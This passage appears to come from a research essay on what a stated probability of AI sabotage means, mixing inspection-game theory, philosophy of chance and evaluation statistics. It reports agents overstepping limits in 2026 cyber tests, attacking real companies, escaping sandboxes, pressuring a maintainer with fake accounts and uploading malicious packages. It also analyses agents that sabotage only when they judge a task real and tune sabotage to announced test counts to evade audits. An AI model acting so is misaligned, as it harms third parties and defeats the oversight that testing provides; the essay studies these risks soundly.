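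John Harsanyi offered another account in *Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (1973). Suppose that on each task the expected gain from sabotage includes a small bonus that only the agent knows, equally likely to be anything between −0.1 and 0.1. The agent now sabotages a task whenever 1 − 10a plus the bonus is above zero. If the auditor checks 10.96 per cent of tasks, the agent sabotages only those with a bonus above 0.096, which are 2 per cent of tasks. The agent never randomises, because the bonus determines its choice on each task, but an auditor who can't see the bonus finds sabotage in 2 per cent of tasks. The sabotage rate also no longer jumps from 1 to 0 at a single audit rate, but falls steadily as audits rise from 9 to 11 per cent. As the range of the bonus shrinks towards zero, the equilibrium audit rate approaches 10 per cent and the sabotage rate stays at 2 per cent.

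Each of these readings assigns the 2 per cent to a different part of the formula for P(failure). If the decoder really randomises, the 2 per cent belongs in s_d(x), the chance of failure on a given input. If it expresses the auditor's belief, it belongs in b(d). If it comes from Harsanyi's small differences between tasks, it belongs in q(x), the mix of inputs. At temperature zero, only the last two readings are possible.

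### A fixed policy can respond only to its input

Brown and Cox say that analysts should model an attacker's decision rule, which maps what the attacker knows to what the attacker does. Nobody can write this rule down for a terrorist group, and the group can change it overnight. A fixed AI policy is already such a rule. It maps its input to what it does, and it stays the same between tasks.

An audit rate can affect a fixed policy only through the text that reaches it, such as a system prompt that describes the audits, a log of past checks or a web page that the agent finds. If a company raises its audit rate from 5 to 15 per cent and nothing in the agent's inputs reflects the change, the agent will sabotage as often as before. Ezell and colleagues noted that it is nearly impossible to know whether terrorists are aware of a new defence. An agent's developer can check for awareness more easily,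 by reading the inputs and by running the same policy on one prompt that mentions 5 per cent and another that mentions 15.

Such tests give the developer a response function, which lists a failure rate for each description of the safeguards. The function, including its jump from 1 to 0 at 10 per cent, is as definite as any rate in the computation argument. The overall failure rate depends on which descriptions the agent encounters, just as the rate of the model that misbehaves in 2032 depends on how many inputs carry that date.

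The formulas in von Stengel (2016), *Recursive Inspection Games*, imply that an agent can have several sabotage rates even within one short job. Suppose an agent has two tasks left and can sabotage one of them. The auditor can check only one of the two, and the agent sees whether a check takes place. With the payoffs used above, and assuming the auditor gains whatever the agent loses, the agent sabotages the first task with probability 1/11. If it waits, it always sabotages the second task when the auditor has already used the check, and never does when the check remains. A tester could therefore correctly report a rate of 1/11, 1 or 0, depending on which input they tested.

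Measured response functions are less orderly than this. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports how often agents complied with a rule when the prompt mentioned fines of different sizes, with 25 runs for each combination. These are the percentages for one model, Kimi K2.5:

| Situation | No fine | Small fine | Medium fine | Large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 94 | 38 | 90 | 96 |
| A peer escaped the fine | 75 | 28 | 74 | 91 |
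| A peer paid the fine | 92 | 100 | 96 | 96 |

With so few runs, the true rate behind the 38 per cent could be anywhere from about 20 to 60, but chance can't explain the fall from 94. The agent broke the rule most often when the fine was small, perhaps because a small fine can be taken as a price for breaking the rule. An agent that weighed gains against penalties would have broken it most often when there was no fine. The best-response models that Cox recommends would have missed this pattern, so the developer would have to measure the function instead of deriving it.

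Incentives can also move models in the direction that theory predicts. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), five models explained which factors had driven a decision, and they left out more factors when the audit rule rewarded omissions. The effect was stronger when the prompt spelled out the incentive. The study does not claim that the models reached an equilibrium.

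A forecast about an AI policy can also be self-defeating. A policy might sabotage one task in ten after reading that its developer rates it safe, and none after reading that its developer rates it dangerous. Either verdict will be false once the policy reads it. But the developer can make a true record by testing the policy on both texts, recording both rates, and keeping the record out of the agent's inputs. Nobody can test Brown and Cox's attacker this way, because the same terrorist group can't be run twice with different news.

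Their point about private knowledge applies only partly to a fixed policy. Everything such a policy can act on is either in its context, which the developer can read, or in its weights, which nobody can read well. The weights might hold a belief, picked up in training, about how often developers audit, or an ability to recognise tests. An assessor who doesn't know what the weights hold is uncertain about the policy's dispositions, which is the uncertainty the belief view describes. Retraining is different, because a developer who keeps catching sabotage and retraining the agent produces a series of policies that can adapt to audits much as an opponent would.

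### When the policy selects the rate

An agent can choose its rate of sabotage as part of its plan. Suppose it wants to sabotage as many tasks as it can while keeping a 95 per cent chance of passing its tests. If it has read that the testers will run it 10,000 times, it should sabotage about one run in 195,000; if it has read that they will run it a million times, about one in 19.5 million. The agent must also be able to act at the rate it calculates, and *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) found that frontier models can take an action at a chosen low rate.

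Each of those rates is a well-defined probability, and the policy that produces them is fixed. But the rates depend on how many runs the developer announces, whereas the failure rate of a valve doesn't depend on how many valves engineers decide to test. If the developer announced and did a hundred times as many runs, the rate would fall a hundredfold, and the developer might conclude that the model had improved. A developer who announced 10,000 runs and then did a million under the same prompt would expect about five acts of sabotage, with less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing none.

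## Does choosing for reasons remove the probability?

An agent that chooses how often to sabotage still has a rate of sabotage. A more radical objection is that an act chosen for reasons has no probability, so the claim that its probability is "below one in a million" is neither true nor false. If so, there would be no rate to measure, as the rate view requires, and the assessors' degree of belief might make no sense either. Philosophers developed the arguments for this objection about people, and how far they apply to an AI agent depends largely on whose probability they concern.

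### Betting on your own choice

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi defends Wolfgang Spohn's 1977 thesis that people should not assign a probability to their doing something while they are deciding whether to do it. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz separates this from a weaker thesis, which rules out only probabilities of 0 and 1.

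The main argument starts from the idea that a degree of belief is the fair price of a bet. Suppose the file-keeping agent is deciding whether to delete the backups, and it values keeping them 4 units more than deleting them. A bookmaker offers it a ticket that costs 10 and pays 15 if it deletes them. The net gain of 5 outweighs the loss of 4, so the agent should buy the ticket and delete the backups. If the ticket costs 4 and pays 6, the net gain is only 2, so the agent should refuse it and keep the backups.

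Both tickets cost two-thirds of what they pay. They would be equally good value to a spectator betting on a horse race, who can't change the result and so cares only about the ratio of price to payout. The agent's response depends on the difference between payout and price, because the ticket works as a bribe. So no ratio measures how confident the agent is that it will delete the backups. If degrees of belief are betting ratios, the agent has no degree of belief about whether it will delete them.

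Levi's version treats the bet and the act as a single decision. Suppose a ticket costs 9 and pays 10 if the agent keeps the backups. The agent has four options:

| Option | Value to the agent |
|---|---|
| Keep the backups, buy the ticket | 4 + 10 − 9 = 5 |
| Keep the backups, no ticket | 4 |
| Delete the backups, buy the ticket | −9 |
| Delete the backups, no ticket | 0 |

At any price below 10, the agent does best to buy the ticket and keep the backups. The fair price is therefore 10, which would mean the agent is certain that it will keep the backups. But Levi also holds that nobody can choose an option they are certain they will not take. Deletion would then not be an option, and the same reasoning would remove every option except the best ones. Rules of rational choice would never exclude any available option. To avoid this, Levi denies that choosers have probabilities for their own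 options.

Spohn also argued, more simply, that choosers pick the act they like best, however likely they are to pick it, so a probability for the act would have no use. Levi agreed that such probabilities would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in deciding, though he said choosers could hold them without contradiction.

### Replies to the betting argument

Rabinowicz accepts that choosers have no fair betting prices for their own options, but concludes that degrees of belief are not always betting prices. A bet can fail to measure a belief because it changes what the belief is about. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek is highly confident of falling asleep tonight, but would be much less confident after accepting a bet that paid a million dollars for falling asleep, because the excitement would make it hard to sleep. People clearly still have degrees of belief about whether they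 will sleep.

Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would not act as a bribe. The agent promises either to buy or to sell a ticket that pays 10 if it deletes the backups, with no idea which the bookmaker will later ask for. Suppose the ticket costs 3. If the agent is 30 per cent confident that it will delete the backups, buying and selling are both worth 0 on average. If it is 50 per cent confident, buying is worth 2 but selling is worth −2, so a cautious agent would refuse. The only price it accepts is the one that matches its confidence. Rabinowicz admits that an agent would rarely be so completely ignorant about the bookmaker, so the bet is more useful for showing that the belief could exist than for measuring it.

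Rabinowicz objects to Levi's version because being willing to do two things together does not imply being willing to do either one alone. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate without being sure of changing lanes. Similarly, the agent may be unwilling to pay 10 for the ticket if it might still delete the backups. Levi answers that the agent controls both acts, so this doubt does not arise. On his view, an agent that had to consider the ticket separately would be predicting the act rather than choosing it.

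Hájek adds cases in which it seems strange to give up the probabilities. In one, you read a file on an unnamed person who faces a decision, form a view of what that person will probably do, and then learn that the person is you. It would be odd if your view vanished, since you have lost no evidence. In another, you are choosing between two job offers and one dean raises the salary offer by $10,000. It seems natural to think that you have become more likely to take that job, even though you are still deciding.

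In *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), Joyce objects to Levi's model of how to measure belief and gives choosers' beliefs about their own decisions a special status. Such a belief can make itself true, since becoming sure that you have decided to do something is part of deciding to do it. Joyce therefore allows choosers to disregard evidence about what they are likely to do. A smoker who has failed to quit nine times can still decide to quit without first working out the odds. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that this leaves little for Joyce and Levi to disagree about. Joyce counts an intention as a kind of belief and Levi's side does not, but both agree that someone who is deciding, unlike a forecaster, does not work out what they will do from evidence.

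### The auditor is not the chooser

The betting argument fails for an auditor, because buying a ticket doesn't affect whether the agent deletes the backups. An auditor who is more than two-thirds confident that the agent will delete them should buy both of the bookmaker's tickets on deletion, and one who is less confident should buy neither. Only the ratio of price to payout matters, as it does for the spectator at the race. Levi likewise says that people can bet in the ordinary way on an act they have no control over, if they don't let their hopes sway them.

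Levi also allows people to assign probabilities to their own future choices before they start to deliberate, so the same person can be an observer at one time and a chooser at another. *Prediction and Decision* (April 2026) separates predicting from deciding even within one moment. In its example, neuroscientists implant a chip in a volunteer's brain and say that they will use it to send the volunteer for a walk at lunchtime. The volunteer can predict the walk from this evidence without having decided to take it.

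When developers, auditors or regulators claim that an agent will sabotage its task with probability below one in a million, they are predicting its choices as observers. Liu and Price imagine a person whose phone assistant uses records of the person's past behaviour to assign probabilities to their choices. Those probabilities exist even if the person can't use them while choosing. An evaluator with logs of a million runs can assign probabilities to an agent's choices in the same way.

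Developers sometimes ask a model what it would do, so the model's own probability for its choice could be part of the evidence. If they ask in a separate conversation, the model is predicting a choice it is not making at the time, which even Levi permits. The answer might be mistaken or dishonest, which is a reason to check it against the model's behaviour, but the question is still meaningful.

### Replaying the moment of choice

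Another argument against assigning probabilities to free choices comes from the debate about free will. Libertarians in this debate hold that people have free will and that it requires choices that earlier events do not determine. Peter van Inwagen devised a thought experiment to show that such choices would be mere chance. Bernáth and Tőzsér (2020) quote his 2000 version in *Rolling Back the Rollback Argument*.

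Suppose Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth, nothing determines which she will do, and she tells the truth. God then returns the universe to its exact state one minute earlier and lets events run forward again, many times. Alice lies in some of the replays. Van Inwagen argues that as the replays go on, the share of lies will almost certainly settle at some value. If she has lied 35 times after 100 replays, 326 times after 1,000 and 3,076 times after 10,000, she seems to have about a 30 per cent chance of lying in each replay. The original occasion was no different from the replays, so she had the same chance then. Whether she lied would therefore be like the toss of a biased coin, and it would not be up to her.

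Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance* (2013), rejects van Inwagen's inference that the share of lies would settle over many replays of Alice's choice. Van Inwagen relies on the law of large numbers, which assumes that each trial has the same probability of success, but his argument is supposed to prove that Alice's choice has a probability. Without that assumption, Alice could lie in the first replay, tell the truth in the next nine, lie in the next 90, tell the truth in the next 900, and so on. The share of lies would then swing between roughly 1/11 and 10/11 forever. Buchak concludes that libertarians can say that free acts have no objective probability before the agent acts. Whether the share would settle is an empirical question, but nobody can run the experiment.

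An engineer can replay a fixed policy's choice by restoring the same weights, context, settings and saved notes. The 10,000 runs per request by Angell and colleagues were replays of this kind. The law of large numbers applies to them because the softmax produces the same probabilities each time, apart from slight rounding errors on shared servers, and the decoder makes a fresh draw from them. If a policy lies half the time, the chance that its first 100 replays follow Buchak's pattern is about one in 10^30. Her reply may hold for Alice's choice, but it gives no reason to doubt that a language model's choice on a given input has a probability.

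If the engineer also restores the seed, the probability becomes 0 or 1, as it did for the toy agent. Van Inwagen's God also restores everything, but Alice's choice can still vary because van Inwagen assumes it is undetermined.

A policy can act for a reason and still make a given choice in a stable share of replays. Suppose a policy deletes the backups in 30 per cent of replays, and the share falls to nearly zero once an engineer stops the policy from registering deletion as useful. The deletions would count as deliberate on the working definition. The policy's goal would explain why the probability of deletion is 30 per cent, and the decoder's random draw would explain why deletion happened in one run and not in another.

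Some libertarians accept a similar arrangement for people. According to Bernáth and Tőzsér, these libertarians hold that a decision can be free even if its last step is like a die roll in the brain, as long as the person's own beliefs and desires caused the roll in the right way. Others require the person to settle each outcome directly. Timothy O'Connor, for example, holds that someone might have a 0.8 probability of deciding to join some students at the pub and still be the one who settles whether to go. Bernáth and Tőzsér object that if the decision were replayed many times and the person settled the outcome each time, the person would also settle how often they went, which leaves nothing for the 0.8 probability to explain. That problem doesn't arise for a sampled policy, because its goals don't settle each outcome separately from the decoder.

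### A freedom that nobody could copy

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks what it would take physically for a choice to have no probability. He looks for what economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, which is uncertainty that nobody can justifiably assign a probability. Ordinary randomness is not enough. A radioactive atom decays unpredictably, but quantum mechanics gives the exact probability that it will decay in the next hour, and few people would call the atom free.

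Aaronson proposes that some quantum states, which he calls "freebits", might have survived undisturbed since the early universe, and that nothing in physics would supply a probability distribution for them. If a brain amplified these states into decisions, even an ideal physicist could not give the odds of what the person would do. Copying the person and watching the copies would not help, because the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics rules out a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. Aaronson offers this as a speculation that evidence could refute. A machine that scanned people harmlessly and then forecast their choices with accurate probabilities would count against it.

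Software would lack this freedom. Anyone with access to a digital program's bits can copy them exactly, run the copies, and count their choices. Drawing seeds from a quantum device would not make a policy freer, because the device would add only ordinary quantum randomness. On Aaronson's account, then, an AI agent's act has a probability because the agent can be copied exactly, while people's acts might not have one because people might be impossible to copy that way.

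However, people write many of the inputs that an agent receives. If human choices had this freedom, the policy's chance of failure on each input would still be exact, but the share of tasks containing that input might have no exact value. The average chance of failure over inputs would then be uncertain, and knowing more about the agent could not remove that uncertainty.

### Chances in a deterministic program

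At temperature zero, an agent always does the same thing on the same input. Philosophers disagree about whether an event in a deterministic system can have a chance other than 0 or 1, where "chance" means physical probability, not degree of belief.

In *Deterministic Chance?* (2007), Jonathan Schaffer argues against chances between 0 and 1 in a deterministic system. One reason is that an event with a chance above 0 must be possible given the past and the laws of nature. In a deterministic system the past and the laws allow only one future, so every other outcome has a chance of 0. Another reason comes from Lewis's Principal Principle. Someone who knew the whole past and the laws could work out what will happen and should be certain of it, so a chance of one half would be no guide to what that person should believe.

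Barry Loewer argues in *Determinism and Chance* (2001) that a deterministic world can contain chances. Physicists explain why ice melts in warm water by assigning probabilities to the arrangements of the molecules, even when they treat each molecule's motion as deterministic. Loewer argues that these probabilities belong among the laws because they make the best summary of the world simpler and more informative. Carl Hoefer, in *The Third Way on Objective Probability* (2007), likewise grounds chances in the patterns of actual events. A well-made roulette wheel lands on each number about equally often, and on Hoefer's view this pattern gives each number its chance, whether or not the wheel's motion is deterministic.

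For the original toy agent, the dispute is mostly about whether to use the word "chance". Suppose its decoder takes a 32-bit seed, which has 4,294,967,296 possible values. If the pseudo-random generator works well, about 2.1 million of those seeds, or one in 2,000, lead the agent to destroy the backups. Schaffer could call this fraction the share of bad seeds and insist that each run has a chance of 0 or 1, while Loewer and Hoefer could call it a chance. Both sides can count the seeds, and on either view an assessor who knows the share but not the next seed should have one-in-2,000 confidence that the next run will end in sabotage. At temperature zero, the same reasoning applies to the share of inputs on which the agent fails.

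### When the observer affects the act

An observer's probability runs into trouble when the observer has some influence over what the agent does. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to install a monitor. With it, the chance of successful sabotage on a task is one in a million; without it, one in 10,000. The developer is an observer of the agent but the chooser of the monitor, and Rabinowicz points out that the strong thesis spreads to any event whose probability depends on the chooser's options. A developer who put the overall chance of sabotage at one in 20,000 would be implying a probability of about 50 per cent of installing the monitor, because

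(1/20,000 − 1/10,000) / (1/1,000,000 − 1/10,000) ≈ 0.505

On Levi's view, the developer should not use that probability while deciding. But Levi does not object to conditional probabilities, so the developer can still state the two chances separately, one for each decision, and these are the numbers the developer needs to decide. A safety claim that doesn't specify whether the monitor is installed combines a forecast of the agent's behavior with a forecast of the developer's decision.

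The observer can also influence the agent by telling it the forecast, as with the policy that read its own safety rating. The philosopher Amanda Askell describes a human case in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019). A machine predicts people's actions with 99 per cent accuracy as long as they don't see the prediction. Bob is a rebel who takes an action if he sees that the machine gave it a probability below 50 per cent, and doesn't if he sees a probability of 50 per cent or more. Any probability the machine shows him will be misleading, even if he is fully deterministic and the machine knows everything about him. Askell suggests this should not worry us much, because it arises only when the prediction is one of the causes of the act.

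A forecast can still be accurate if nobody shows it to Bob. Some agents are also easier than Bob to forecast in public, because their behaviour changes gradually with the forecast. Suppose a policy sabotages 10 per cent of tasks when its prompt gives a forecast of zero, and this rate falls by 4 percentage points for each percentage point added to the forecast. A forecast of 1 per cent would be too low, since the policy would then sabotage 6 per cent of tasks, and a forecast of 2.5 per cent would be too high, since it would sabotage none. A forecast of 2 per cent would be correct, since it would sabotage 2 per cent.

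## Which situations a measured rate speaks for

Hiding a forecast from the agent stops the forecast from changing what the agent does, but the forecaster still has to choose which past runs to learn from. The file-keeping agent's next task could be grouped with all the tasks this policy has handled, only those that mention backups, or only those that run at night with nobody watching. If sabotage is more common in some of these groups than in others, the estimated probability of sabotage on that task depends on which group the forecaster uses.

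### One case, many populations

In 1876 the logician John Venn considered the probability that John Smith, an Englishman aged fifty with tuberculosis, would live to sixty-one. Suppose 70 per cent of Englishmen aged fifty lived that long, but only 20 per cent of people with tuberculosis did. Smith belongs to both groups. Counting only fifty-year-old Englishmen with tuberculosis seems better, but Smith also has an occupation, a home town and a family history, and every added detail leaves fewer people to count, until the group contains only Smith and its survival rate is 0 or 1.

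The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named this the problem of the reference class. A reference class is the population whose frequency someone applies to a single case. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics.

Hájek's 2007 paper *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* argues that the reference class problem affects other interpretations of probability as well as frequentism. A propensity belongs to a kind of set-up, and one run belongs to many kinds, such as runs with an unspecified seed and runs with one particular seed. An assessor who lets frequencies guide degrees of belief has to choose which frequencies to use. An assessor who accepts any consistent set of beliefs avoids the choice, but Hájek objects that such probabilities give no guidance about what to expect. His remedy is to treat conditional probabilities as basic, so that "the probability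 of sabotage" is incomplete until a condition is added, such as "given a task drawn from last month's customers".

A failure rate with an explicit input distribution already has this form. It is hard to decide what to put after "given", and some real break-ins by AI agents in 2026 show how much that choice matters.

### Counting break-ins

The break-ins happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to hack into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic wrongly told its models that they had no internet access, and some attacked real companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, describes the three incidents that Mowshowitz pointed out and covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In September, after a wider search of about 481 million transcripts,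 Anthropic added a fourth incident and found no others as severe.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in July during exercises in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were runs of Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

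These counts yield at least seven rates:

| Runs | What counts as a failure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cyber tests with possible internet access | An incident of access to real systems | 3 of 141,006 | 1 in 47,000 |
| The same tests | A run that took part in an incident | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider search | An incident | 4 of 481 million | 1 in 120 million |
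| Transcripts in that search with signs of internet access | An incident | 4 of 9.2 million | 1 in 2.3 million |
| UK AISI, all seven models | A run with unsanctioned action | 10 of 122 | 1 in 12 |
| UK AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | A run with unsanctioned action | 1 of 35 | 1 in 35 |
| UK AISI, Mythos 5 | A run with unsanctioned action | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 |

The highest of the seven rates is about 25 million times the lowest, and all seven are correct. Part of the gap comes from which events each organization counted. Anthropic counted cases in which a model got into a real system, whereas UK AISI also counted failed attempts, such as a malicious code change that a human reviewer rejected. Anthropic's first two rates differ because four runs attacked the same company, which can be counted as one incident or four failures.

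Most of the gap comes from which transcripts the search included. The 481 million transcripts include training episodes, logs from subagents (helpers that an agent starts for parts of a task), and many tests unrelated to hacking. Most of these gave the model no occasion to break into anything. If Anthropic added ten billion arithmetic exercises to the search, the rate would fall about twentyfold without any model becoming safer.

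The 141,006 runs are a better match for a future hacking exercise. But they cover many models, and Anthropic did not break the count down by model, so nobody can compare Mythos 5's rate there with its rate of one in five at UK AISI. The first scan also missed a batch of transcripts from runs with internet access, one of which contained the fourth incident.

The figure of 9 in 43 covers one model on two simulated networks. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Even if the runs had been independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.

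The rate also changes with the task. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 capture-the-flag runs. It tried to escape its sandbox, a sealed-off environment, in 59 per cent of runs on ordinary coding tasks. It never carried out a simplified copy of the attack that OpenAI's agents had made on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

None of these figures is the rate at which Claude breaks into computers. A customer who uses Claude to tidy spreadsheets belongs to none of the populations in the table. The customer also uses a different policy, because a fixed policy includes the surrounding software, and the models in the break-ins ran without the anti-hacking filters that Anthropic attaches to its released models.

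With a fixed policy, testers can at least replay one exact situation, the narrowest possible class, which nobody could do for John Smith. In one of the July incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. Anthropic cautiously took this as a hopeful sign. It later restarted the model many times from that moment and let it run for up to 10 more actions. The model backed off in only 5.5 per cent of the replays, so the original ending was probably lucky. However, no future run will begin with the same 1,238 actions, so a forecaster has to widen the class again to make use of the 5.5 per cent.

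### When tests can stand in for future runs

Assessors can use tested runs to predict future ones if the runs are exchangeable, a condition that de Finetti made central to the theory of degrees of belief. Runs are exchangeable if changing their order does not change the probability of any pattern of results. With three runs, for example,

P(fail, pass, pass) = P(pass, fail, pass) = P(pass, pass, fail)

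Exchangeable runs need not be independent. Model C destroys the backups either always or never, so the outcome of any one of its billion runs determines the outcome of all the others. The runs are still exchangeable because none of them has a special position.

Exchangeability alone limits the probability that every test passes and the deployed run then fails. Suppose a developer plans n tests followed by one deployed run. There are n + 1 ways for exactly one of these runs to fail. Under exchangeability they are equally probable, and they are mutually exclusive, so each has a probability of at most 1/(n + 1). One of them is that every test passes and the deployed run fails. A developer who plans 999,999 tests can therefore say in advance that the chance of this is at most one in a million. The argument needs no prior and no assumption about what the policy is like. However, the bound applies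 to the whole plan, before any results are known. Once every test has passed, the chance that the next run fails can be higher, as it is for Model C if passing every test is itself unlikely.

The guarantee depends entirely on the deployed run being exchangeable with the test runs, as it would be if all n + 1 runs were drawn at random from one population. UK AISI's runs were not exchangeable even with one another, because an agent that started late could find accounts left by one that started early, but not the reverse. Deployed runs differ from tests in more ways than that, and a capable model may be able to tell whether it is being tested or deployed.

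### A policy that acts only when it judges the stakes real

Suppose the file-keeping agent never sabotages a task that it takes for a test, and sabotages a task that it takes for real with probability h. Let t be the share of tests that it takes for real, and u the share of deployed tasks that it takes for real. Then

failure rate in tests = t × h

failure rate in deployment = u × h

If no test ever fools the agent, t is 0 and the agent never fails in tests, however many are run. Three million tests without a failure would still rule out a failure rate of one in a million in tests, but the rate in deployment could be anything from 0 to 1. Mowshowitz worried about this kind of context-dependent misalignment.

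Tests that only occasionally fool the agent still provide some evidence about deployment. If t is one in 100, three million clean runs show that t × h is below one in a million, so h and the deployment rate are both below one in 10,000. Showing that the deployment rate is below one in a million would take 300 million clean runs. This calculation assumes that the agent is as likely to act in a test that fools it as in real work.

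Statisticians often correct for a mismatch between a sample and the population of interest by reweighting. If d(x) is the share of tests that consist of input x, and q(x) is its share of deployed tasks, then

failure rate in deployment = Σ_x d(x) × [q(x) / d(x)] × s(x)

where s(x) is the chance of failure on input x. This is importance sampling applied to inputs instead of outputs, and it works only if the tests include every kind of input that occurs in deployment. Suppose they do not:

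| Kind of task | Share of tests | Share of deployed tasks | Failure rate in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine filing | 50 per cent | 94 per cent | 0 |
| Files mention a replacement agent | 50 per cent | 1 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Live systems with nobody watching | 0 | 5 per cent | Unknown |

The raw failure rate in the tests is 2 per cent. Reweighting the first two rows brings it down to 0.01 × 0.04, or 0.04 per cent. The last row can't be reweighted, because it has no test results and its weight would be 5 per cent divided by zero. The true rate in deployment is therefore between 0.04 and 5.04 per cent, and further tests from the first two rows won't narrow that range.

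The problem is worse if the agent can recognise tests. The category that matters is then "tasks the agent believes are real", and the testers can't see which tasks belong in it. Even if the tests match deployment perfectly by subject, length and customer, the agent might not believe any of them are real.

### What models do when they suspect a test

Two suspicions that a model can have about its situation can bias a measured rate of harmful behaviour in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may be more willing to do damage, so simulated tests would overstate the rate in real use. A model that thinks its alignment is being tested may behave better than usual, so tests would understate the rate. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) calls the first suspicion simulation awareness and reserves the term evaluation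 awareness for the second.

Researchers at UK AISI began with the most serious of the nine runs, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, while describing the maintainer as a simulated "persona". To find out whether this belief was driving the attack, they replayed the run from just before the submission. A long-running agent periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers inserted up to 16 statements into that summary saying that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let Mythos 5 continue on a simulated internet.

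Mythos 5 went on attacking in all 25 replays with 16 edits, as it had with no edits. When stopped and asked, it usually answered, once there were about four or more edits, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Only a section explicitly telling it not to attack greatly reduced how often it attacked, to three of 25 replays.

So the model's belief that the maintainer was fictional was not the only reason it attacked. That is alarming, but it would make measurement easier. If a model behaves the same whether or not it has reason to think its target is real, its failures in simulation should carry over to the real world. The replays are limited evidence that this model behaves that way, because they began after it had already committed to the attack and were themselves simulations.

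Anthropic found a more complicated pattern in another Mythos 5 incident, in which the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. When evidence that the target was real, such as genuine security certificates, was added just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. The share in which it went ahead with the upload stayed at about 45 per cent. Adding a single line stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped every upload by the original route, but in 22 per cent of replays the model then looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

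Position in the context also mattered. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, and in 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. This may be why 16 statements inside a long summary had so little effect at UK AISI. The rate varies with the wording and placement of the message, so "told that the target is real" is too broad to be a reference class.

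The model is unreliable at telling real systems from simulated ones. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, they classified 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its actions. It also took the date, 2026, as proof that it was in a simulation.

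Mistakes of this kind also occur in ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6.1 Sol, which reports reasoning about being in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of the company's internal deployment traffic. Suppose a policy does harm only when it thinks nothing is real, and it thinks so in 0.76 per cent of its real tasks. To keep its overall rate of harm below one in a million, it would have to do harm in fewer than about one in 7,600 of the tasks where it thinks nothing is real.

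The clearest experimental evidence on evaluation awareness comes from tests published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI systems for deception. They trained the OpenAI models o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from the user, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in an alignment test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became rarer if the model believed it was being tested and more common if it did not. They could not rule out that the rates fell partly because the models had become better at recognising tests.

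UK AISI ran into the same difficulty a year later with much stronger models. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also searched the models' reasoning for signs of awareness.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60 per cent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 per cent |
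| Opus 4.8 | 8 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 per cent |
| Opus 5 | 1 per cent |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 per cent |
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0 |

Mythos 5 wondered whether it was in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs. The later Claude models attacked far less but wondered this much more often. The drop in the attack rate from 60 per cent to almost nothing could therefore reflect better alignment, better recognition of tests, or both, and the researchers say that they cannot tell which. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, correctly stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might attack less often if it believed that its targets were real.

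A measured rate of zero is just as hard to interpret. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues had four models act as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. In later tests, UK AISI found no spontaneous sabotage by Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7 either, but could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

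### More realistic tests

Building tests that the model can't distinguish from real work raises t towards u. It helps to take the test material from deployment, as OpenAI did when it had an unreleased model answer real ChatGPT conversations. This helps a lot with conversations, because the model's input is only text that a user really wrote.

An agent sees much more, because it can inspect certificates, time a server's replies and read the messages of supposed colleagues. A language model writes the human messages in Anthropic's simulations, and Anthropic concedes that they may read that way. UK AISI had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the replays because the model so often recognized that they weren't real. The only way to remove such clues completely is to let the agent act on real systems, and UK AISI's live tests show the drawback of doing that.

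Realistic tests can also leave out relevant situations. Anthropic had run many hacking exercises before the incidents, but none that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Making the old exercises perfectly convincing would not have revealed the problem.

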